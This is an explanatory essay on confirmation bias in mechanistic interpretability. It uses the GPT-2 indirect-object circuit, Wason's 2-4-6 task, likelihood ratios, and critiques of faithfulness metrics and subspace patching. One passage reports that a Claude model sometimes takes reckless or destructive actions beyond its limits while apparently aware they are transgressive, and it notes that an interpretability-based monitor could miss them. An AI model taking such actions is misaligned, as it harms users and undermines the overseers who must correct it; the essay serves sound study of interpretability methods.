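# Confirmation bias in mechanistic interpretability and the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

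## Circuits, component roles and how they are tested

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the inner computations of trained neural networks, aiming at "translating them into human-understandable algorithms" (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box*). The work is necessary because developers don't write these computations by hand. They design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, and the finished network can do things they cannot explain.

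A typical finding in mechanistic interpretability is that some part of a network does a particular job. Researchers usually form a hypothesis about the part and then run experiments on it. An experiment can come out as the hypothesis predicts even if the result would have been the same had the part been doing something else. Confirmation bias, the habit of searching for, reading or weighing evidence in a way that favours a hypothesis already held, makes this easy to miss. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with 29 authors, says that "conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace" in the field. Intelligence analysts face a similar difficulty, and Richards Heuer devised Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to help them. The analyst uses a matrix to rate each item of evidence against every hypothesis. Whether this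 procedure could help interpretability researchers depends on what their experiments can show.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum. Every token position has a *residual stream*, the token's original vector plus whatever the layers so far have added to it.

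Attention heads move information between positions. To produce its output at the last word of a sentence, a head assigns a weight to that word and every earlier one, takes information from the positions with large weights (it *attends* to them) and adds the result to the last word's residual stream. Separate sets of learned weights determine where a head attends and what information it takes from there. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. After the final layer, an *unembedding* step converts the residual stream into a logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

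A *component* is any part of the network that researchers can study separately, such as one attention head or one MLP layer. A *circuit* is a set of connected components said to carry out a particular task.

The standard example of a circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They scored the model by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. Over 100,000 such sentences, this *logit difference* averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The model is much smaller than current ones, but people still use the task as a test case, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) does,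 partly because the answer is a single token and there are many earlier findings to compare with.

### Ablation, patching and the logit lens

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what changes. A crude version sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the component's usual output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way and switched to *mean ablation*. They replaced a head's output at the final "to" with its average output over sentences built on the same template with three unrelated names, and recomputed the later layers. The average preserves the information that the head outputs some name, but not which name.

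Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter saves a component's activity on one input and pastes it into a run on a slightly different input. For example, the experimenter might change only the second "John" in the Mary and John sentence to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". If pasting one head's activity from the altered sentence into a run on the original shifts the model's output from "Mary" towards "John", that head carries information that differs between the two sentences.

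The choice of sentences determines what activation patching traces. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the options for this task. Changing who gives the drink to whom, as in the example above, traces both the identity and the position of the indirect object. Swapping the two names everywhere, including the giver's, traces only the identity, because the indirect object is now "John" but stands where "Mary" stood. Patching will not reveal a component that responds only to what the two sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next.

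Copying activity from the altered sentence into the original run tests whether a component is necessary for the right answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If two heads do the same job and either one is enough, disrupting only one changes nothing, so an experimenter who tests only for necessity will conclude that neither head matters.

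The *logit lens* applies the unembedding step to the residual stream at a middle layer, without changing the model, and lists the tokens that score highest there. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, where the top-ranked token at the word "Tower" in layer 20 is "France" and "Paris" is third. The lens is a quick way to form hypotheses about a layer but a poor way to test them, because later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token, and information the model relies on may never appear as one. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the lens also misses a component's effects through other components, because it measures only the direct effect on the output.

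### The circuit and its name movers

With these tools, Wang and colleagues arrived at a circuit of 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups. They proposed that the circuit carries out a simple algorithm that finds all the names in the sentence, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
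| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and pass on where |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same duplication by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are ablated |

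The right-hand column contains the interpretations. Each entry is a *component role*, the operation that a component is said to perform, and some entries have stronger evidence than others.

The name movers have some of the best evidence for their role. Wang and colleagues began at the output and worked backwards using path patching, a refined form of patching that sends the pasted activity directly to one chosen target while the other heads stay frozen at their original values. For each head, they sent activity from a sentence with three random names straight to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) caused a large drop in the logit difference. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so they called these two heads negative name movers. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) later gave 10.7 a broader role.

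Next they looked at where the three helpful heads attend. On average, the heads put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". From this they hypothesised that the heads attend to the correct name and copy whatever they attend to, and they called them name movers. The paper introduces this name before it reports the tests of copying.

The first test found that, across 500 samples, the more a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. The second test computed a *copy score*. It passed the residual stream at a name's position through the head's output weights, as though the head had attended only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

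That comparison makes the copy score informative, because most heads fail the test. But the inputs were all names, so the score cannot distinguish a head that copies names from one that copies any token. An appendix to the same paper reports that most of the name-moving heads also push towards the next token in repeated strings of random tokens. These heads may therefore copy tokens more generally, and the label "name mover" may reflect the use of names in the test sentences.

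Other roles are supported by less evidence. For the duplicate token heads, Wang and colleagues checked attention patterns on random tokens but acknowledged that, for lack of time, they had skipped the weight analysis that would "fully validate" the role.

They also tested the circuit as a whole by measuring its *faithfulness*, which is how closely the circuit, run alone, reproduces the behaviour of the whole model. They mean-ablated every attention head outside the circuit and measured the logit difference again. It fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. This result supports the list of heads, but it is little evidence for the roles assigned to them, because the figure would still be 87% if the labels in the table above were shuffled.

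Even for the list of heads, a close match to the full model is weaker evidence than it seems, because a smaller circuit with about half of the heads came within 0.1 of the full model. Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to see whether the two would degrade together. They did for random sets of heads, but when a search procedure picked sets to make the gap between circuit and model as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect.

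### Presence, effect and operation

One can claim that the name "Mary" is present in head 9.9's output, that the head affects the model's answer, or that the head copies names. These claims need different evidence, though people conflate them in conversation.

Presence is the easiest to show. Researchers can do it with the logit lens or with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a component's activity. But a network can hold information that it never uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. Some language models encode grammatical properties irrelevant to the task they were trained on. In human brains, the category of an object a person sees can be read from much of the visual system, but only some of those areas predict how the person will classify it.

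Showing an effect requires an intervention, and ablation and patching work well for this within limits. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an intervention supports only a claim about how that edit changes some measure of behaviour over a given set of prompts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) likewise classes patching and many circuit-ablation studies as support for claims that a component causally supports a behaviour, which it separates from claims that a network implements a particular higher-level model.

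People usually want to know what operation a component performs. Hu and colleagues distinguish *causal relevance*, which means that changing a component changes the behaviour, from *causal role*, which is what the component does to produce the behaviour. The same intervention effect can fit several accounts of the role.

For example, suppose we knew only that patching name mover head 9.9 cuts the logit difference, which is Mary's score minus John's. That result would fit equally well with a head that raises "Mary", one that lowers "John", or one that copies any token it attends to, name or not. The attention data and the copy score, which come from other experiments, together count against the explanation that the head lowers "John".

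Ablation can also mislead because the rest of the system reacts. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. If experimenters suddenly silence a particular brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden loss disturbs circuits downstream, so the immediate breakdown doesn't reliably show what the region itself does. In a neural network, other components can hide the effect of an ablation. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because the backup heads took over. Judging the name movers by that drop alone would lead to the wrong conclusion that they hardly matter.

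Hu and colleagues' advice is to state the operation, derive what should happen if that account is right and a rival is wrong, and design the intervention around the difference. The 2022 study contains a good example of exactly this, for the S-inhibition heads. Patching had shown that these heads turn the name movers away from "John". They could be sending the name itself ("avoid John") or a location ("avoid the place where the repeated name first stood"), and either account predicts that spoiling the heads will hurt. So Wang and colleagues built sentences that pull the two apart and patched the heads' output from those. With the location kept and the name replaced by a random one, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the name kept and the location reversed, it fell to −0.99, which means that the model now preferred "John". Both signals are there, and location counts for more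 than twice as much. No amount of plain ablation would have shown that. (Nor is it always possible to find such a test, since some rival mechanisms fit every available result equally well.)

### When people act on the role

People want to know a component's role because it lets them predict what happens on untested inputs, whereas a known effect covers only the prompts already tried. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, so they predicted that repeating the other name as well would cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. The prediction they drew from the role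 held, but people can also draw predictions from a wrong role, and those predictions seem just as authoritative.

A mistake of this kind does no harm in GPT-2 small, but developers now use the same sort of evidence to judge models that people rely on. Anthropic tried out interpretability methods as practical tools when it assessed the alignment of its model Claude Opus 4.6 (whether it behaves as intended). In its assessment of the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them.

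That is a claim about what some internal activity does. Suppose, for illustration, that the activity responded to mentions of rules and permissions in the prompt and did not reflect any assessment of the action. It would still be present, and altering it might well still change the model's behaviour. But the statement about awareness would be false, and developers who believed it would be trying to correct deliberate rule-breaking in a model that had made a mistake. A monitor built on the same signal would miss destructive actions whenever the prompt mentioned no rules.

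## Confirmation bias and evidence that separates hypotheses

A researcher can give a component the wrong role even when the experiments are careful and the results are reported accurately. Psychologists have studied this kind of honest error since at least 1960, mostly by setting students small puzzles, and Heuer drew on their work when he designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Nickerson (1998) reviews the research in *Confirmation Bias* and uses the term for one-sidedness that people do not notice in themselves. People test hypotheses one-sidedly even when they don't care whether the hypotheses are true.

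### Where the bias enters

It can enter when someone chooses tests, reads the results, weighs them or decides to stop.

*Biased search* means choosing tests that are unlikely to disprove the hypothesis. For example, someone who believes that an attention head copies names might run it only on names.

*Biased reading* means seeing in a result what one expected to see. Nickerson describes an experiment by Darley and Gross, who showed two groups the same video of a child taking a school test. People who believed the child came from a well-off family rated her work above her grade level, and people who believed she came from a poor family rated it below.

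*Biased weighing* can happen even when someone interprets every result correctly. A believer in astrology may admit that a prediction failed but still give it less weight than one that came true.

*Early stopping* means ending the investigation once the hypothesis looks good, before running the tests that might have spoiled it.

Working scientists also show confirmation bias. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) analysed recordings of 12 meetings at three molecular biology laboratories. Of the 417 results that came up, 223 went against the scientists' predictions. For 196 of those, the scientists first blamed the method, suspecting, for example, a wrong incubation temperature. When a result matched a prediction, they usually went straight to the next planned experiment. They had some reason for suspicion, since they knew that such experiments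 often go wrong. But a wrong incubation temperature can also produce the result a scientist hoped for, and someone who checks only the unwelcome results will miss those errors.

Confirmation bias differs from deliberate deception because a biased researcher believes their case is fair, unlike a lawyer who builds a one-sided case on purpose. Nickerson admits that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. He cites the physicist Robert Millikan, who published 58 of his 107 observations of the electron's charge and left out those that didn't fit his hypothesis. We can't tell from the count alone whether Millikan honestly thought the omitted observations were faulty.

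Fitting a hypothesis to results already seen is a separate problem, and it can happen even to a researcher who had no favourite hypothesis beforehand. The researcher looks at some data, thinks of an explanation, and then cites the same data as evidence for it. Because the explanation was made to fit those data, testing it requires new data. For example, an attention pattern suggested the name movers' role to Wang and colleagues, and the copy score they computed afterwards could test it.

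### The 2-4-6 experiment

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To find the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each choice, and learned after each set whether it fitted. They were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. Students who announced a wrong rule could keep trying, up to a total of 45 minutes.

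Wason deliberately chose a broad rule: any three numbers in increasing order. A student who thinks the rule is "even numbers going up by two" can keep proposing sequences that fit this guess, such as 8, 10, 12 and 14, 16, 18, and will hear "yes" every time.

Six students announced the right rule at their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. Many of those who were wrong later found the right rule. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026), which gave a version of the task to eleven language models, puts the number of students who eventually succeeded at 21.

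Wason used the written reasons to measure how the students searched. He counted a set of numbers as compatible if it agreed with the reasons a student had given, and as incompatible if it broke them. The ratio of incompatible to compatible sets averaged 1.79 for the six students whose first answer was right and 0.24 for the 22 whose first answer was wrong. Fifteen of those 22 never tried an incompatible set. The 22 also stopped earlier, after 3.7 sets on average, compared with 8 for the other six. Eighteen of the 22 announced a rule that contained the reason they had given for their first set.

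The students' notes show the difference. One who succeeded kept dropping a property to see whether it mattered. She tried 2, 6, 10 (the gap is no longer two), then 2, 6, 8 (the gaps are no longer equal), then 1, 17, 23 (the numbers are no longer even), and found the rule in nine minutes. Another tried 1, 3, 5, then 16, 18, 20, then 99, 101, 103, and announced that the rule was adding two, because the numbers "can hardly have any other connection". Told that this was wrong, she proposed that the middle number is the average of the outer two, which was also wrong. After three more sets, she proposed that the third number equals the second plus the difference between the first two, which is the previous rule in different words, and she gave up after 45 minutes.

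Twenty-nine students is a small sample, and it is hard to infer what they intended from the numbers they proposed. Nickerson recounts Wetherick's objection that a student might propose 3, 5, 7 either to support "going up by two" or to rule out "even numbers". Wason replied with further analyses and experiments, in which some people clearly understood how to rule out a hypothesis but many did not.

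Hearing that they were wrong helped some students. Thirteen announced exactly one wrong rule, and ten of them found the correct rule on their next attempt, after testing more widely. Wason noted that real life has no experimenter to tell people that they are wrong, and this also applies to someone who announces the role of an attention head.

### When a positive test can refute a hypothesis

Most of Wason's students relied on *positive tests*, which test cases where their hypothesis predicts a "yes". Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that this habit is often sensible and that Wason had built a task in which it must fail. Whether a positive test can refute a hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth, and the tester doesn't know this relationship in advance. Their example is a student who believes the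 rule is "increasing by 2".

| True rule | Positive test (numbers that increase by 2) | Negative test (numbers that don't) |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Always gets a "yes", so cannot refute | 2, 4, 7 gets a "yes" and refutes |
| Three even numbers | 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" and refutes | 4, 6, 2 gets a "yes" and refutes |
| Consecutive even numbers | 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" and refutes | Always gets a "no", so cannot refute |

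The top row describes Wason's task. If the bottom row applied instead, a student who tested only cases outside the hypothesis would never find the mistake.

Klayman and Ha also worked out which kind of test is more likely to expose an error, and their argument applies to attention heads. Suppose that 10 of a model's 100 heads copy names, and that a researcher's rule for spotting them also picks out 10 heads, 6 of them correctly. A positive test, on a head the rule picks out, has a 4 in 10 chance of exposing an error, while a negative test, on a head the rule passes over, has a 4 in 90 chance. More generally, if the property and the hypothesis each cover a fraction *p* of all cases, a positive test is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to expose an error as a negative one, or nine times as likely in this example. Positive tests are therefore more likely to expose an error when the property is uncommon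 and the hypothesis covers about as many cases as the property does.

Positive testing causes trouble when the hypothesis is too narrow, which can easily happen with a hypothesis about a component's role. The copy score used only names as inputs, so it was a positive test of "this head copies names". A head that copies any token would also pass it, just as 8, 10, 12 always passes under Wason's rule. The repeated strings of random tokens worked as a negative test.

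People can do better without giving up positive tests. Klayman and Ha describe a version of the 2-4-6 task in which the experimenter labelled each set "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying "yes" or "no" as Wason had. People ran even fewer negative tests than usual, yet they solved the task far more often. They treated MED as a second rule to discover and ran positive tests of that too. In the original task, people seem to have lacked a rival hypothesis to think about.

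### The likelihood ratio

A rival hypothesis matters because it lets a researcher check whether a test can tell the two hypotheses apart. Klayman and Ha discuss studies in which people had to find out whether someone was an extrovert, and often chose to ask what the person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts give similar answers to that question, so an answer that sounds extroverted is hardly evidence of extroversion.

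The *likelihood ratio* measures this. It is the probability of a result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if another hypothesis is true. A result is *diagnostic* between the two if the ratio differs from 1, and the further from 1 it is, the more the result should change someone's mind. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

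In symbols, for hypotheses H1 and H2 and a result E:

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = (P(H1) / P(H2)) × (P(E | H1) / P(E | H2))

The bar means "given", so P(E | H1) is the probability of the result given that H1 is true.

Suppose a researcher is studying a head that matters for the Mary and John sentences from the previous section. Either it copies the name "Mary", or it carries the position where "Mary" stood. The researcher considers these equally probable, so the odds are 1 to 1. (All the probabilities that follow are invented for illustration.)

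The researcher ablates the head, and accuracy falls. This result had a probability of 0.9 whether the head copies the name or carries the position, because the model would need the head's output just as much in either case. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the odds are still 1 to 1. The result still feels like progress to a researcher who favours copying, because they predicted it. Repeating the ablation on another thousand sentences would make it more certain that the head matters, but would not change the odds between the two roles.

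People are prone to this mistake because they tend to think about only one of the two probabilities. In a task Nickerson describes, a patient has two symptoms and either disease A or disease B. People learn how common the first symptom is among patients with A. They can then ask either how common the second symptom is among patients with A or how common the first is among patients with B. Most ask about A again, although they need the figure for B to calculate a likelihood ratio.

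Suppose the researcher swaps the order of the names, so that the sentence begins "When John and Mary went to the store". John still gives the drink, so the right answer is still "Mary". The researcher then pastes the head's output from the original sentence into the run on the swapped one. If the head copies the name, the model should still answer "Mary", with probability 0.9. If the head carries the position, its output now points to the place where "John" stands, and the probability that the model still answers "Mary" is 0.2.

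The model answers "Mary". The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so the odds move from 1:1 to 4.5:1, and the probability that the head copies the name rises from 50% to 82%. If the model had switched to "John", the ratio would have been 0.1/0.8, and the probability would have dropped to 11%.

Averaged over the two hypotheses, "Mary" had a 55% chance of being the answer. A 55% chance of gaining 32 points balances a 45% chance of losing 39. Klayman and Ha found the same balance in rule testing, where supporting and refuting results contribute equally to the expected change in belief. So if a researcher is already almost sure how a test will come out, that outcome can barely raise confidence in the hypothesis.

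Using a formula doesn't prevent biased weighing, because the researcher still chooses the probabilities. A researcher who favors the copying account might put the chance of "Mary" under the position account at 0.2 when 0.6 would be fairer. With 0.6, the same result brings the probability of the copying account to only 60%.

The 82% figure also depends on one of the two accounts being true. A third possible account is that the head copies any token, which also predicts "Mary" with probability 0.9. If all three accounts start with equal probability, the test leaves the two copying accounts at 45% each and the position account at 10%. The result makes the position account much less likely but doesn't help separate the two copying accounts.

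### Staying with a favoured hypothesis

It can be reasonable to be stubborn about a hypothesis at first. Early experiments are often faulty, so a scientist who dropped every hypothesis at the first bad result would drop many good ones. Nickerson describes how Kepler spent years trying to fit the planets' orbits to a nested set of regular solids. The scheme was wrong, but the same belief that the heavens obey a mathematical harmony kept him calculating until he found his three laws of planetary motion.

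Stubborn people may also help the group they belong to. *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning 2* (2026) discusses simulations in which a group of agents tries to learn which of several slot machines pays best. An unlucky run can lead the whole group to abandon the best machine too soon, but agents who are slow to change their minds keep trying it. With too much bias, though, agents never abandon their bad beliefs, and the group stays divided. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, likewise found in a simple model that biased scientists can outperform unbiased ones. He also found that small changes in who is connected to whom can turn such a community's performance from excellent to abysmal.

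These arguments support less than they seem to, because in the simulations the benefit goes to the group and depends on somebody continuing to test the alternative. Nickerson similarly thinks that real science succeeds less because scientists criticize their own ideas than because they are eager to refute other people's. If one team studies an attention head and nobody else has proposed a different role for it, nobody is trying to refute the team's explanation.

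Choosing what to work on is also different from deciding what to believe. A researcher may reasonably spend six months on the copying account because it looks the most promising, but that is no reason to count the ablation result as support for it.

The molecular biologists were stubborn in a reasonable way. They followed up 154 of the 223 results that had contradicted their predictions, and 84 of those results recurred. Fugelsang and colleagues report that the scientists then mostly stopped blaming the method. They offered theoretical explanations for 51 of the 84, compared with only 27 of the 223 at first. They changed their minds because their experiments could contradict their predictions and repeatedly did. A researcher whose tests would give the same result under every rival hypothesis will never get an unwelcome result to follow up.

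## How a circuit study comes to favour its first hypothesis

A circuit study begins with something a network can do and ends with a published list of components and their roles. In between, according to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test those hypotheses. When a hypothesis fails, they revise it or divide the network differently. But the researchers also decide which sentences to use, how to score the circuit, what to intervene on, what to call each component and which other explanations to test, and any of these decisions can let a wrong hypothesis survive.

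Researchers have since rechecked prominent findings at each of these points. They found errors and fragile results, but these do not show that anyone was biased, because a researcher with no favourite hypothesis would have got the same results from the same sentences and ablation.

### Which sentences the researchers read

A common way to guess what a neuron does is to run many sentences through the network and read the ones that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, a language model from 2018, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer were about the meaning of songs. From these questions alone, a researcher could reasonably have concluded that the neuron responds to song titles.

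Bolukbasi and colleagues started with a single dataset, in which many neurons seemed to have clear meanings. Many of those meanings disappeared when they tried another. Among Wikipedia sentences, one of these neurons responded most to those that began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. Among sentences from novels, it responded most to those about people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

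To find out how common this was, they read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. Some sets held the top-ranked sentences for a neuron, some held those for a *random direction* (an arbitrary weighted mixture of all 768 neurons in the layer), and others held random sentences. Two people read each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

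| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both readers saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern is poor evidence that a neuron represents a concept. Even if every concept neuron showed a pattern, a pattern would be only 1/0.82, or about 1.2, times as likely from a concept neuron as from a neuron that is no better than an arbitrary mixture.

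The patterns arise because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so questions about songs, for example, lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from one such cluster, and the available clusters depend on the dataset. Across the four datasets in the study, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions along which the frequency of a word changes steadily in all four datasets, so BERT may have meaningful directions, but they conclude that reading the top sentences from one dataset is a bad way to find them.

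Some patterns probably came from the readers. In 15 of the 29 random sets, at least one of the two readers saw a pattern. One reader reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another reported 40 in 25 sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute part of the illusion to an annotator's "(overactive) imagination". These counts measure how readily interpretability researchers see patterns, but not confirmation bias, because the readers had no hypothesis about a set before they read it.

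In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues described it as a general difficulty that single neurons and attention heads respond to several kinds of input. Circuit studies are especially likely to miss some of these kinds because their sentences usually come from a few templates. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, all about one person giving something to another, so they assigned each head in their circuit a role based on a very narrow range of English sentences.

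### How they score the circuit

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recalculated this score with other reasonable methods and got very different results, some above 100% and some below 0%. A score above 100% means that the right name's logit exceeds the wrong name's by more in the circuit than in the full model, and a score below 0% means that the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit.

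Anyone who tests a circuit has to make several choices. They can ablate whole heads or only particular connections between heads. They can use mean ablation or paste in a head's activity from one other sentence (*resample ablation*). They can ablate at every token or only at the tokens where the circuit is supposed to be inactive. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

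For the Mary and John circuit, the score depends heavily on whether researchers ablate heads or connections. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. They find this worrying because that test matches the original hypothesis best. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated at every token than when they kept to the specified positions. The score was also higher for sentences that name the giver first, and it rose with the number of sentences averaged.

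A circuit's score can even depend on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 2 and 3. If we average first, both come to 2.5 and the circuit scores 100%. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 50% and 300%, which average 175%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and their circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Calculating the percentages first gives substantially higher scores for their circuit, because a sentence on which the full model has little preference can produce an enormous percentage. Some single sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

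Miller and colleagues found similar swings in two other published circuits. One completes the documentation of Python functions, and they judge that its discoverers might have trusted it much less after a resample ablation of connections. The other recalls which sport a famous player plays. If we mean-ablate that whole model, it guesses among three sports and is right about a third of the time. If we resample-ablate it, the pasted activity always comes from a player of a different sport, and accuracy drops to 0%. So the two methods start from different floors. (The researchers who studied the sports model were trying to locate where it recalls the fact, and had not claimed to have the full circuit, so the low score does not refute them.)

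Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, if a hypothesis specifies connections, the test should ablate connections. Other choices depend on what the researcher wants to know. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit has to supply that information to score well. Mean ablation keeps that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name comes next. We can therefore learn little from a faithfulness score unless we know how the researchers calculated it.

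This freedom can protect a hypothesis even when the researcher is honest. Suppose one method gives 40% and another gives 87%. A researcher who believes in the circuit will probably find a respectable reason to prefer the second. If the first method had given 87%, the researcher would have had no reason to try another.

### Testing a circuit with the method that found it

A good score is also weaker evidence for a circuit when the same method was used to find the circuit and to test it. Suppose a program ablates each connection in a network, keeps the ones whose loss hurts performance and discards the rest. If the researcher then tests the circuit by ablating everything the program discarded, performance will probably hold up, because the program discarded those connections on the grounds that ablating them did little harm.

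Miller and colleagues demonstrated a version of this problem on tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs instead of training. One of these transformers computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation leaves this information intact and makes the connection seem unnecessary, while zero ablation removes it and makes the connection seem essential.

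Conmy and colleagues had earlier used this network to test three automatic circuit-search methods. They defined the "true" circuit using zero ablation, but the methods used resample ablation or approximations of it, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and redefined the "true" circuit using resample ablation. All three methods then recovered it perfectly. The network and its known program were the same in both tests, and the apparent quality of the search depended on whether the search and the definition of the "true" circuit used the same kind of ablation.

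A circuit can still fail such a test, because two connections may each be dispensable while the other is present. Ablating both at once will then show that the program should not have discarded both. But passing the test mostly shows that the method is consistent with itself.

Wang and colleagues' study was partly circular in this way, because they used the same templates, the same kind of three-name sentence and the same logit difference both to find the heads and to test the circuit. Their prediction that repeating the second name would confuse the model was a more independent test, because it used new sentences and could have failed even with a perfect faithfulness score.

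### Interventions that create the effect

Researchers increasingly look for roles in something smaller than a head or a layer. The activity of an MLP layer in GPT-2 small is a list of 3,072 numbers, and a *direction* is a fixed set of weights for combining them into one value. That value might represent, for example, whether the giver's name came first. *Subspace patching* changes only this value and leaves the rest of the layer's activity alone. For a direction v of length 1:

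patched activity = original activity + (value on the other input − value on the original input) × v

Researchers can find a suitable direction with *distributed alignment search*, a training procedure that adjusts v until patching it changes the model's output in the way they predicted. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the search can succeed even when the model does not store the information along v.

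They give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes a number x and computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so it returns x. The output comes entirely from the third hidden number. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

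We can also patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction that combines the first two hidden numbers in equal parts. This changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, although the network never uses either of the first two numbers to pass on its input. It works because the variation in the first number moves the second away from 0, which activates a path that is normally *dormant*.

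Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8, so it should not contain a direction that controls which name the model picks. Makelov and colleagues trained such a direction there anyway, using pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. They measured how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means that the preference disappears on average. They also measured how often the model switched to the wrong name.

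| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that later layers cannot read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole layer slightly helped the model, but patching one direction within it removed nearly half of the preference. Most of that effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues took out the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. At least three quarters of the layer's dimensions are lost this way, so a direction found by training can draw on a lot of variation that never reaches the rest of the model. They still count the direction in the residual stream as a success for the method,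 and they supported it with further experiments on how the model uses it.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, dispute the word "illusion". They argue that real information can lie partly along dimensions that later layers ignore, because the inputs vary along those dimensions too. Losing some of the effect when we remove that part therefore does not prove that the direction was spurious.

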